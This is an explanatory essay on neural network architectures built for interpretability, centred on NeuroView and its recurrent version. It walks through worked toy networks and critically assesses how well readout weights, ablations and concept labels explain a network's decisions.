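# Neural network architectures that show how hidden units feed decisions

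## Hidden units and two questions about them

A neural network uses a long series of small calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of the scene. The numbers in those calculations are set by training on examples rather than by hand. Engineers call the intermediate results hidden units, and a large network has so many that its makers can usually read the answer but not explain how the units produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this problem back to before 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn units that stand for recognisable features.

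Most of this research examines networks that are already trained. A smaller part changes the network's design so that a reader can see from the learned parameters how each hidden unit, or group of units, affects the output. These designs include direct connections from every unit to the output, final layers that use only a few units, layers that multiply units together, and networks with very few connections.

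### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a classifier that has to choose between two names for a photograph, "ski resort" and "forest". Its input is two numbers, the share of the picture that is white (0.7 here) and the share that is green (0.2). Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer has two units:

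A = ReLU(2 × white − 1 × green − 0.2) = ReLU(1.0) = 1.0

B = ReLU(−1 × white + 2 × green + 0.1) = ReLU(−0.2) = 0

The value a unit takes on a particular input is its activation. The second layer works in the same way, with A and B as its inputs:

C = ReLU(1.5 × A − 1 × B) = 1.5

D = ReLU(0.5 × A + 1 × B) = 0.5

The last step, the readout, has no ReLU. It adds up weighted activations into one score, or logit, per class:

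ski resort = 2 × C − 1 × D = 2.5

forest = −0.5 × C + 2.5 × D = 0.5

Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. That gives 88% for ski resort and 12% for forest. This is a feedforward network because information flows only from input to output. Image networks follow the same plan with many more units. In these networks, a "unit" usually means a filter channel, which has an activation at every position in the picture.

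The units are hidden in the sense that the training data specify the inputs and the right answers but not what A, B, C and D should compute. They differ in how directly they affect the answer. C has an activation of 1.5 and a readout weight of 2 for ski resort, so its contribution to that score can be read off as 3.0. A has no readout weight and affects the score only through C and D, so finding its influence requires following the arithmetic through both. In an ordinary classifier, every hidden layer except the last affects the scores only through later layers, as A does. VGG-16, a standard image network, has fifteen hidden layers, and only the last connects directly to the readout.

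### What a unit responds to, and how the decision uses it

One can ask which inputs make a hidden unit's activation high and how the class scores change when that activation rises or falls. People often treat an answer to either question as an answer to both.

In the small network, C responds to white pictures, and its activation counts as evidence for ski resort. If C's readout weight for ski resort changes from 2 to −2, C's activation on every photograph stays the same, so someone who studied only its responses would not notice the change. But the ski resort score drops from 2.5 to −3.5, and the classifier picks forest. The readout weight alone doesn't show what C responds to either, because a unit that responded to snow, white sand or a photographer's watermark could also have a weight of 2.

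Trained networks show the same split. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component of a language model, a network that continues text. The component activates most strongly on sentences about business and finance, but it promotes the idea of war in the output. This makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but I doubt anyone would guess the effect from the business sentences alone.

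Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 6,800 such components in two language models on both counts. One fired reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it did not usefully steer the text towards that subject. Another steered the text towards hair, although none of the words that triggered it most strongly were hair words. Components rarely scored high on both counts. Those in early layers tended to score well on response and those in late layers on output, while those in the middle layers scored low on both. The middle-layer components may still affect the output in other ways, because the output score counts only a rise in the particular words predicted from a component's weights.

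### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for finding out what units in image networks respond to. The researchers assembled photographs with labels for over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marks the regions above that level. It then scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked regions and the concept divided by the area covered by either. The best-scoring concept becomes the unit's label if its score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it did not change how networks ranked against one another.

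*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the first three. IoU gives the label "dog" a score of 2/3, "animal" 3/6 and "pet" 1, so it penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad. IoU was one of five methods, out of the 18 compared, that passed the paper's two basic checks for this.

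A network's accuracy depends little on whether its units can be given labels of this kind. The 2017 team took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and replaced them with random blends of one another. Later layers can undo the blending exactly, so the network classifies as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

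A label also leaves out much of what a unit does, because it describes only the unit's highest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the output came from the images that activated it most. Across all units of the image network ResNet-50, the top 0.2% of images accounted for about 1.5% of the effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the label "snow" would be correct but would miss most of what the unit does.

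A highlighted region also cannot show something that is missing from the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that image classifiers use absences as evidence. For example, the lack of another breed's snout can count as evidence for an Irish setter. This requires only a negative weight and some other source of positive input. Unit A above already has both, since green lowers its activation.

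Even an accurate label for what a hidden unit responds to leaves open how the network uses that unit to make decisions. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose labels, then tests them by erasing the named object from the image. Erasing a steam train took one unit's activation almost to zero. This tests what causes the unit to respond, but not how its response affects the network's decision. For language models, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether explanations written by GPT-4 picked out the units that mattered to the model's behaviour. On most tasks, the explanations did about as well as choosing units at random.

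### Ablation and interaction

To learn how a unit affects a decision, researchers usually ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero, its average or some other value, and measuring what changes. Setting C to zero in the small network cuts the probability of ski resort from 88% to 15%. Setting A to zero also silences C and D, and leaves the two classes at 50% each. Ablation therefore works even for units like A that have no readout weight.

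Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined ablation with Network Dissection in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They took a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and zeroed the 512 units of its last convolutional layer one at a time. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Zeroing all four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Zeroing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while keeping only those 20 and zeroing the other 492 left it at 77.7%.

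This is much better evidence than a label because it ties the named units to a particular decision, but it still depends on what one measures. Removing the 20 ski resort units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so someone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the units were unimportant.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) points out that the effect of removing a unit also depends on which other units are intact. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(P + Q − 1), where P and Q are the outputs of two other units. If both are 1, the result is 1. Removing either one reduces the result to 0, and so does removing both. Each unit alone appears to account for the whole result, so the separate losses add up to twice the joint loss. A joint effect of two or more units that is not the sum of their separate effects is called an interaction.

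### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have units, as long as the features are rarely present together. One unit then takes part in several unrelated features. This is a reason to doubt that the single unit is the natural thing to study, which is the premise of both labelling and ablation.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number, h = first − second, encodes two on-or-off features. If h is 1, the first feature is present; if it is −1, the second is. The code fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, this happens in one input in 400, so a pair of ReLUs can recover both features nearly perfectly. A linear step, such as a readout, can recover at most half the variance of either.

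A unit with two unrelated roles, like the snow-and-dogs unit, does not prove superposition. A network can blend two features across two units, so that each unit responds to both, even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. Superposition in large trained networks is still a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Network Dissection and ablation are post-hoc methods, which explain a network after it has been trained. Post-hoc attribution methods do this by scoring how much each input feature or unit mattered, usually for a single input. The alternative is to build the explanation into the architecture, so that the quantities a reader inspects are the ones the network uses to compute its answer.

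The main argument for building it in is faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs, and not only its answers. Two classifiers could agree on every test photograph even though one relies on snow and the other on ski lifts, because every snowy test scene contains a lift. The explanation "it relies on snow" would predict both classifiers' answers on the test photographs but would be faithful only to the first. The two would give different answers on a photograph of snow without a lift. Shi and colleagues use a similar standard, requiring a faithful explanation to predict the results of changes that were not used to construct it.

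Building the explanation into the network helps with this only up to a point. We know that C adds 3.0 to the ski resort score because the network performs that multiplication, but what C stands for is still an open question. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) favour built-in designs, but warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that the visible quantities may encode spurious correlations unless training constrains them.

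Explanations also differ in how many inputs they cover. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation global if it concerns the whole network and local if it concerns a single prediction. C's readout weight of 2 is global because it is the same for every photograph. Its contribution of 3.0 is local because it depends on the photograph; for a mostly green one, C is zero and contributes nothing. A built-in design can supply both kinds of explanation. Post-hoc methods can also supply global ones, such as Network Dissection labels.

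### Three senses of coordination

Units can work together on a decision in three ways, and the small network contains all three. C and D add their contributions of 3.0 and −0.5 to the ski resort score, and neither changes the other's contribution. A and B interact inside C, because B can cancel A's input only until the ReLU reaches zero, after which more of B has no effect on C. A feeds forward, affecting the scores only through C and D.

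An ordinary deep network mixes addition, interaction between units and feeding forward across many layers, and each special design makes one of them easy to read. Short readouts show how the units' contributions add up, as does NeuroView, which gives every unit its own readout weight. Bilinear layers replace the ReLU with multiplication, which puts the interactions between pairs of units into the weights. Networks with few connections show how units feed forward, since a reader can trace the few paths into and out of each unit.

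## Connecting every unit directly to the output: the NeuroView design

NeuroView gives every hidden unit, in every layer, its own readout weight for every class, so even an early unit like A in the ski resort example is connected directly to the output. CJ Barberan, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk introduced the design in *NeuroView* (2021). They objected that nobody could tell exactly which of a network's units contribute to a particular decision. Network Dissection had labelled units one at a time, and NeuroView was an early, explicit attempt to show how all of them combine. Its designers wrote that it establishes a "direct, causal link" between the state of each unit and the decision.

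### Building a NeuroView network

The builder starts from a standard architecture, such as AlexNet or ResNet-18, removes its usual final layer and collects the outputs of the units in all the layers that remain. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squashes each output z to a value between 0 and 1. In an image network, the builder then reduces each channel's map of outputs to one number by taking its maximum or its mean. These numbers form one long list, q(z), with an entry for every unit in the network. A single linear classifier turns the list into class probabilities:

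y = softmax(W q(z) + b)

W has a row for each class and a column for each unit, and b holds one constant per class. Training adjusts W, b and all the earlier layers together, starting from scratch.

The designers describe the squashing as vector quantization, or replacing continuous values with entries from a fixed set of codes. The sigmoid is a soft version of the simplest code for a unit, 1 for on and 0 for off. It replaces a hard switch because training needs a slope to follow. A hard switch is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the layers beneath it would get no signal about how to improve.

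In the small ski resort network, the snowy photograph gave A, B, C and D activations of 1.0, 0, 1.5 and 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73, 0.50, 0.82 and 0.62. Suppose training gives the four units weights of 1, −1.5, 2 and −0.5 for ski resort, with b at zero. Their contributions are then 0.73, −0.75, 1.64 and −0.31, which add up to a score of 1.31. A reader can now look up A's own contribution, 0.73.

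B outputs zero on this photograph but still lowers the score by 0.75, because the sigmoid of zero is 0.5. A ReLU's output is never negative, so if a unit uses one, its squashed value lies between 0.5 and 1. Half of the unit's weight is therefore always added to the score, whatever the picture contains, and acts like part of the constant b. The effect of B's activity on one photograph depends on how far its squashed value is from 0.5, not from zero.

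The choice between maximum and mean also affects what a weight refers to. With the maximum, a unit that detects snow can send the same number to the readout for one bright patch as for a whole mountainside. The mean depends on area, but a middling value could come from a weak response everywhere or a strong one in a corner. Neither value shows where in the picture the unit responded.

All the layers train together with the new readout, so the result is a different network from the original. Reading the units and weights of a NeuroView version of AlexNet explains that version's decisions, but not those of an AlexNet already trained and deployed.

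### Accuracy

The designers compared NeuroView networks with ordinary versions of the same networks on Places10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, and on other standard datasets. A NeuroView ResNet-18 reached 93.1%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary version, and a NeuroView AlexNet reached 89.6%, compared with 79.6%.

The ResNet-18 pair suggests that the readable design reduces accuracy little, if at all. The gap is 0.6 points, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether a second run would have widened or reversed it.

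The ten-point gain with AlexNet is harder to attribute to chance, but it may be unrelated to readability. Direct connections give every layer a short path to the output, which strengthens the training signal. ResNet-18 already has shortcuts around its layers and AlexNet has none, which would explain why only AlexNet gained so much. A larger readout with more weights to fit could also have helped.

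Comparing readouts of equal width can separate these explanations. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) ran such a control on a related design in *Head2Toe*. They froze a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained only a linear readout for each of 19 new tasks. Adding the most helpful intermediate layer to the usual last-layer readout doubled the number of inputs from 2,048 to 4,096 and improved accuracy by 3.5% on average. For the control, they filled the extra 2,048 inputs with the last layer of a second, separately trained ResNet-50. Accuracy was only 1% lower than with the intermediate layer, even though they had picked the best intermediate layer for each task by its test score. So intermediate layers held something useful, but much of the gain was also available from any good set of extra features. The same may be true of the NeuroView AlexNet.

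### From units to concepts

W has too many weights for a reader to take in. VGG-16, the scene classifier discussed earlier, has 4,224 filter channels in its convolutional layers, so even a ten-class NeuroView version would have more than 42,000 readout weights. To make the weights readable, the designers grouped units under concept labels like those from Network Dissection. For each class, they add up the readout weights of all the units that share a label. The sign of the total shows whether the concept counts for or against the class.

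For the class "ballroom", the concept "chequered" counted in favour and "sky" counted against. Both make sense, since ballrooms often have patterned floors and are indoors. "Sky" is the more interesting of the two because its negative weight shows that the absence of a concept can be evidence for a class.

A label's total can be high simply because many units share that label. Suppose three "chequered" units have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 for ballroom, which total 0.6. If the network also has 40 "wood" units, each with a weight of 0.02, then "wood" totals 0.8 and ranks higher, although no single wood unit has much effect. The total also ignores activation, so a unit with a large weight that fires on one photograph in a thousand counts for more than a unit with half the weight that fires on all of them. Multiplying each weight by the unit's average activation on pictures of ballrooms, measured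 from its resting value, would give a fairer ranking, but the ranking would then depend on the pictures used as well as the network.

The labels also cover only part of what a unit does, as Oikarinen and Weng showed. Some of the weight in the "sky" total therefore acts on photographs where the unit is responding, more weakly, to something else. "Sky counts against ballroom" is best read as a hypothesis about the network. To test it, one could switch off the sky units and see whether the network starts to mistake outdoor scenes for ballrooms.

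### The recurrent version

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as hourly measurements or the words of a review, one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new hidden state, which is the list of its unit activations, from the new input x(t) and the previous hidden state: h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)). The function F is the same at every step. An ordinary recurrent classifier computes its class scores from the last hidden state alone, so early inputs affect the scores only if that state retains information about them.

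Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, connected the hidden states from all the steps to the readout and gave each step its own weights. For a sequence of T steps the class scores are

f(x) = V(1)·q(1) + V(2)·q(2) + … + V(T)·q(T), where q(t) = ReLU(h(t)).

Each term is one time step's contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the score. A ReLU replaces the image version's sigmoid, so a unit with a value of zero now contributes nothing. In the two most common recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, hidden units can also take negative values. The ReLU sets these to zero in the readout, but the next step of the recurrence still uses them.

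This readability is only partly new, although the paper presents it as something earlier recurrent networks lacked. One of the paper's own baselines, average pooling, adds up V·h(t) over all the steps with a single shared V, so its score also splits exactly into one contribution per step. NeuroView-RNN adds weights that can differ from one step to the next, so a reader can learn something about timing from them before looking at any particular input.

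Barberan and colleagues tested the design on 20 datasets from a standard archive of time series, using simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 32, 64 or 128 hidden units. The best NeuroView version for each dataset beat the best ordinary or average-pooled network on 14 datasets, tied with it on three and lost to it on three. The table shows three of the wins and all three losses.

| Dataset | Best other network | Best NeuroView version |
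|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 49.61% | 74.68% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 60.10% | 83.95% |
| Rock | 74% | 82% |
| Chinatown | 98.83% | 98.54% |
| CBF | 99.77% | 98.55% |
| Ham | 81.90% | 80.95% |

Some of NeuroView's wins are very large, partly because the networks it was compared with did poorly. On the OliveOil data, 15 of the 18 ordinary and average-pooled networks scored exactly 40%, as expected if they gave the same answer to every example. The NeuroView versions scored between 90% and 93.33%. Being easier to train is a real advantage, but it doesn't make a network the better classifier once both kinds have trained properly.

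Other gaps are too small to interpret. The Rock accuracies all differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 50 examples. The best NeuroView GRU scored 76% on Rock and the best ordinary GRU 74%, a difference of about one example. The figures are also the best test scores across the three network sizes, which inflates the results for both designs.

On video clips of people doing different activities, a NeuroView network that combined image filters with an LSTM scored 78.3%, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary version. But the NeuroView networks were trained with a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

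### Removing time steps

The most direct check of the weights uses the Chinatown data. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) describes these data as pedestrian counts from an automatic counter in one Melbourne street, covering 363 days of 2017. Each day is a series of 24 hourly counts, and the task is to tell business days from weekend days. A classifier that always answered "business day" would be right about 71% of the time, since five days in seven are business days. The ordinary simple recurrent networks scored between 72% and 74%, so they had learned almost nothing.

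The researchers averaged the NeuroView GRU's weights over the hidden units at each step. Counting from zero, the highest averages were at steps 4 to 7 for one class and steps 0 to 3 for the other, all in the night and early morning. This agrees with *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples* (2020), which analysed the same data separately with a different kind of model. It found many pedestrians around midnight at weekends and hardly any on weekdays, and described this overnight activity as a better guide than the total number of people.

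The agreement is encouraging, but the hidden state at step 7 contains traces of every input since step 0. A large weight on step 7 therefore does not show that the count at that hour matters, since it may reflect the count from several hours earlier.

Barberan and colleagues then set the steps with the highest average weights to zero and measured accuracy again.

| Time steps set to zero | Test accuracy |
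|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 43.87% |
| 10 | 89.5% |

Removing just one of the 24 steps lowered accuracy by almost 24 points, and the first two removals seem consistent with the weights ranking the steps by how much information they supply. But accuracy then more than doubled between five removals and ten, which should not have happened if the weights ranked the steps that way.

The researchers' explanation is that the larger removal also eliminated steps with negative weights. Invented numbers show how this could work. Say that a day counts as a weekend if its total is above zero, and that the steps fall into these groups:

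| Group of steps | Weekend | Business day |
|---|---|---|
| High-weight steps | 5 | 1 |
| Negative steps | −3 | −3 |
| All other steps | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | −3 |

With every step included, the classifier labels both kinds of day correctly. Removing the high-weight steps changes the totals to −2 and −4, and the classifier calls every day a business day. The remaining steps still distinguish the two kinds of day perfectly, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Removing the negative steps as well changes the totals to 1 and −1, and the classifier again labels both correctly.

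The real figures fit this account. If the network had only lost information and fallen back on the more common answer, its accuracy would have stayed near 71%. It fell to 43.87%, so the network must have been labeling many business days as weekends. The rebound to 89.5% with only 14 of the 24 steps also shows that the ten steps with the highest weights were mostly dispensable. The fall at five steps therefore measures how far the removal unbalanced the score, and is a poor measure of how much those hours reveal about the day.

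Zero is also a poor substitute for missing data here. The paper describes the test as leaving out the information in a time step, and in its supplementary experiments the researchers set the input itself to zero. An input of zero at three in the morning could mean an empty street, as on a business day. The change would also pass through the recurrence into every later hidden state, so it would do more than remove one term from the sum. Replacing each step's contribution with its average over all the days would have kept the score balanced and avoided both problems.

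A second test, on recordings of insect wingbeats, went more smoothly. Barberan and colleagues examined a single class, which a NeuroView LSTM recognized with 81.1% accuracy. Setting the input to zero at the step with the highest weight lowered accuracy to 80.0%. Zeroing ten steps lowered it to 70.0%, and zeroing 30 lowered it to 61.1%. Zeroing one or five steps with negative weights left accuracy unchanged, and zeroing ten raised it to 82.2%.

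This is the pattern expected from the weights, and there was no rebound. But the sequences have around 250 steps, and nobody measured the effect of zeroing 30 of them at random. Long stretches of silence might hurt any classifier. Accuracy on one class can also rise because the network gives that answer more often, even when it is wrong, and only the figures for the other classes would show this.

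### Width and fixed length

Connecting every unit at every time step to the output makes the final layer large. For Chinatown, whose series have 24 steps, a network with 128 hidden units has 24 × 128 = 3,072 inputs to its final layer, where an ordinary recurrent network has 128. The Rock series have 2,844 steps, so the number rises to 364,032. Barberan and colleagues could still train all their networks on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so the size is manageable at this scale. However, the final layer grows with the length of the sequence, which doesn't happen in an ordinary recurrent network.

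In image networks, NeuroView keeps its readout fairly small by reducing each channel to one number. Evci and colleagues instead divided each channel's map into patches and averaged within each patch, to keep some information about position. With small patches, ResNet-50 yields 1.7 million features, and a readout for 397 classes needs about 660 million weights.

They dealt with this by selecting features. A first round of training penalizes each feature's weights as a group across all the classes, which drives the weights of most features towards zero. They then score every feature by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, keep a fraction of the highest scorers, and train a new readout on those. The result matched full retraining of the network on average across the 19 tasks, with 0.6% of the training computation. They aimed to adapt networks to new tasks with little computation,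 but a reader would also have far fewer weights to inspect. The score has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a concept that supports a class from one that counts against it.

For image networks moving to a new task, a linear readout on a frozen network did just as well as a deep one. NeuroView-RNN trained everything from scratch because the frozen version was expected to do worse. The frozen version also has the advantage of reading the units of an existing network.

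Separate weights for each time step also mean that every sequence must have the same length. For film reviews, the researchers kept the first 1,000 words and padded shorter reviews with zeros. The NeuroView GRU scored about two percentage points below an ordinary GRU with each of three word encodings. With the best encoding, it scored 90.12% and the ordinary GRU scored 91.87%. The researchers attributed the lower scores to the padding.

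Weights by time step are informative when each position has a fixed meaning, which is not the case in film reviews. In the Chinatown data, step 3 is always the same hour of the night, but the 300th word of a review could be anything, and its weight is the same whether the word is "perfect" or "the". The researchers took the five highest-scoring reviews for each class and listed the words at the ten positions with the largest weights. They found "bad", "dodgy" and "pointless" for negative reviews and "happy" and "perfect" for positive ones, but also pronouns and prepositions. Because these reviews had the most extreme scores, strong words were likely to appear at almost any position.

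### How direct and causal the link is

A unit's squashed value is linked directly to a class score through one multiplication and one addition. If the value rises by 0.1 and the others stay fixed, the score changes by 0.1 times the weight, on every input. In that narrow sense the link is also causal, and no experiment is needed to confirm this.

In a running network the other values do not stay fixed, because a unit in an early layer also feeds later units that have their own readout weights. Its weight therefore reflects only part of its influence. The sigmoid makes the weight an even less reliable guide to that influence. If a unit's output doubles from 4 to 8, its value after the sigmoid rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so its direct contribution to the readout barely changes, while later layers receive the full doubling.

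The squashing helps with comparisons between units, since a large weight has little effect if the activation it multiplies is always tiny. Evci and colleagues point out that weight size can be treated as importance only if all the features have the same range, so they rescale each layer. NeuroView's sigmoid keeps every value between 0 and 1, but some units may use only a small part of that range. If one unit moves between 0.50 and 0.55 while another covers most of the range, equal weights give them very different effects. The recurrent version has no such rescaling step, and its charts show average weights without the activations. Averaging over a step's hidden units also lets large positive and negative weights cancel out, so a step that matters a great deal can look unimportant.

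The experiments do not fill these gaps. Neither paper reports repeated runs, so it is unknown whether the same concepts or time steps would rank highest in a second run. Neither compares its removals with random ones, such as zeroing five randomly chosen steps of the 24 in Chinatown. Neither compares the weights with post-hoc attribution scores for the same networks, so there is no evidence that the special readout finds anything an existing method would have missed. The papers do establish that one can build a network in which every unit has a readable direct effect, usually without losing much accuracy.

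All three of NeuroView's designers later contributed to *Visualizing Linear RNNs Through Unrolling* (Casco-Rodriguez, Burley and colleagues, 2024), which examines recurrent networks without using a weight for every unit. The method treats a network with linear recurrence as one long feedforward network and draws the boundary where its decision changes from one class to another. The drawings show how complicated that boundary is and which frequencies in a signal the network is sensitive to around a given example.

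*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, challenges the use of fixed weights more directly, arguing that static summaries of weights often miss causal interactions that last only a few steps. The researchers ablate units during short time windows and estimate how strongly each unit drives the others at each moment. On artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the working circuits with high precision. In networks built to follow the anatomy of the brain's visual system, it also found units whose contributions occurred only at particular moments and did not appear in static analyses.

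## What a readout weight says about a unit

A trained NeuroView network has a list of readout weights for each class, and *NeuroView* recommends looking for the largest ones to find "which units are contributing the most per class". Even when every weight is visible, though, a unit with a large weight for "ballroom" may not matter for ballrooms, and even if it does, whatever it detects may not be typical of them. Networks with two or three units are enough to show both problems.

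### Weight and contribution

A large weight adds little to the score on average if the unit rarely fires. Suppose one unit has a weight of 5 and an activation of 1 on one photograph in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Another has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 1 on half of all photographs and 0 on the rest. On average, the first adds 0.005 to the score and the second adds 0.25. The first unit may still determine the answer on the few photographs where it fires, so its importance depends on which photographs are being considered.

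Average contribution is also a flawed measure. A third unit with a weight of 5 and an activation of exactly 1 on every photograph would have the largest average contribution, but it would add 5 to every photograph's score and so could not help tell photographs apart. Multiplying each unit's weight by the standard deviation of its activation, which measures how much the activation varies, gives 0.16 for the first unit, 0.25 for the second and zero for the third.

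The size of a weight can also be arbitrary. In the ski resort network, C = ReLU(1.5 × A − 1 × B), with readout weights of 2 for ski resort and −0.5 for forest. Multiplying C's two incoming weights by ten raises its activation on the snowy photograph from 1.5 to 15. If C's readout weights are then divided by ten, to 0.2 and −0.05, every score on every photograph stays the same as in the original network, and C still contributes 3.0 to ski resort. But D's ski resort weight of −1 has gone from half the size of C's to five times its size, so a ranking by weight would now put D first.

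Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which does pick out one version. With the rest of the network held fixed, the penalty is smallest when C's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. Reaching that point means scaling C up by a factor of about 1.07, which changes its readout weight from 2 to 1.87. This value is definite, but it comes from keeping the weights small, without regard to C's importance. NeuroView's sigmoid rules out this exact trade between incoming and outgoing weights, because doubling a unit's input doesn't double its value after the sigmoid.

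### What softmax leaves open

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Adding the same amount to a unit's weight for every class therefore doesn't change them either. Here is one classifier with two units and two classes, written in three ways.

| Weights of units 1 and 2 | Version one | Version two | Centred |
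|---|---|---|---|
| First class | (2, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Second class | (1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |
| First minus second | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

If both activations are 1, the scores are 1 and −2 in version one, and 0 and −3 in version two. The first class gets a probability of 95% in both versions. But unit 1's weight for the first class is 2 in version one and −1 in version two, so a reader of version one would say that the unit supports the class, and a reader of version two would say that it opposes it. Only the bottom row describes the classifier's decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives the same reason for working with score differences in language models: the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities, while a single logit doesn't correspond to any probability.

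Centring removes the ambiguity by subtracting each unit's average weight over all the classes from its weights. This turns versions one and two into the third. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, centre the logits themselves for this reason.

A centred weight compares a class with the average of all the classes, which may not be the relevant comparison. Take a unit with weights of 1 for ski resort, 3 for forest and −7 for beach. Their average is −1, so the centred weights are 2, 4 and −6, and the unit appears to support ski resort. But when the choice is between ski resort and forest, higher activation of this unit favours forest. For a particular pair of classes, the reliable measure is the difference between their weights.

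The ambiguity also affects comparisons between classes. Barberan and colleagues compared the weights of 18 classes in a dataset called Fungi using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite lists of numbers to 1 for lists in the same proportions. They found that class 5 resembled class 16 and was unlike class 9. The two classes in the table above have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in version one, 0.32 in version two and −1 after centring, even though the classifier is the same in all three cases. I would want the Fungi comparison repeated with centred weights before relying much on it.

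### Why two-class weights mirror each other

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. On one training example, the slope of this loss with respect to a unit's weight for class k is

(p(k) − t(k)) × activation,

where p(k) is the predicted probability and t(k) is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the t's, so the slopes for one unit add up to zero over the classes. With two classes they are exact opposites. If the network gives the right class 70% and the unit's activation is 2, the slopes are −0.6 and 0.6, and whatever training adds to one weight it takes from the other.

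Weights that start small and random therefore end up close to mirror images of each other. This would happen with any data, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

For the Chinatown pedestrian counts, Barberan and colleagues noticed that the positive weights for one class became the negative weights for the other. They thought this made sense for a two-class problem, and concluded that the prediction for each class focuses on different time steps. If the loss was cross-entropy, as is standard, the mirroring follows from the training rule, because the slopes for the two classes' weights are opposite and equal in size. They trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that preserves this symmetry because it adjusts each step by the recent size of the slope.

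Their two charts then show one set of numbers twice. Steps 0 to 3 are highest for the second class because they are lowest for the first. The charts are still informative, but they show a single learned contrast, in which activity in the hidden state at steps 4 to 7 pushes the decision one way and activity at steps 0 to 3 pushes it the other.

The mirroring persists under weight decay. The part of a unit's weights that all classes share has no effect on the predictions, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero, moving the weights towards the centred version. With two classes, the centred weights are exact opposites. With three or more classes and no weight decay, plain gradient descent still keeps the sum of a unit's weights at its starting value, but Adam does not, because it rescales each class's gradient separately.

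### Units that help without being informative

Multiplying a unit's centred readout weight by its activation accurately measures what the unit adds to the score, but the unit may still carry no information about the class.

Let z be the class, 1 for ski resort and −1 for forest, and let n be a disturbance such as glare, with a value of 2 or −2. All four combinations are equally likely. One unit responds to brightness of any kind, h1 = z + n, and another responds only to glare, h2 = n. (These units can go negative, but adding 3 to both would prevent that without changing the argument.) With weights of 1 and −1, the score is h1 − h2 = z, which always gives the correct class.

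| Class z | Glare n | h1 | h2 | Score h1 − h2 | Score without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 (wrong) |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Glare is just as common in forests as at ski resorts, so h2 alone doesn't help tell them apart. Yet its weight is as large as h1's, and setting it to zero cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. Statisticians call such a quantity a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by cancelling something irrelevant in another variable.

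Part of the fall to 50% comes from a misplaced cut-off, as in the Chinatown removals. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −2 raises accuracy to 75%. A more flexible readout could reach 100% from h1 alone, because h1 takes a different value in each of the four cases. The ablation therefore measures how much this readout depends on h2, but is weak evidence of how much information h2 carries.

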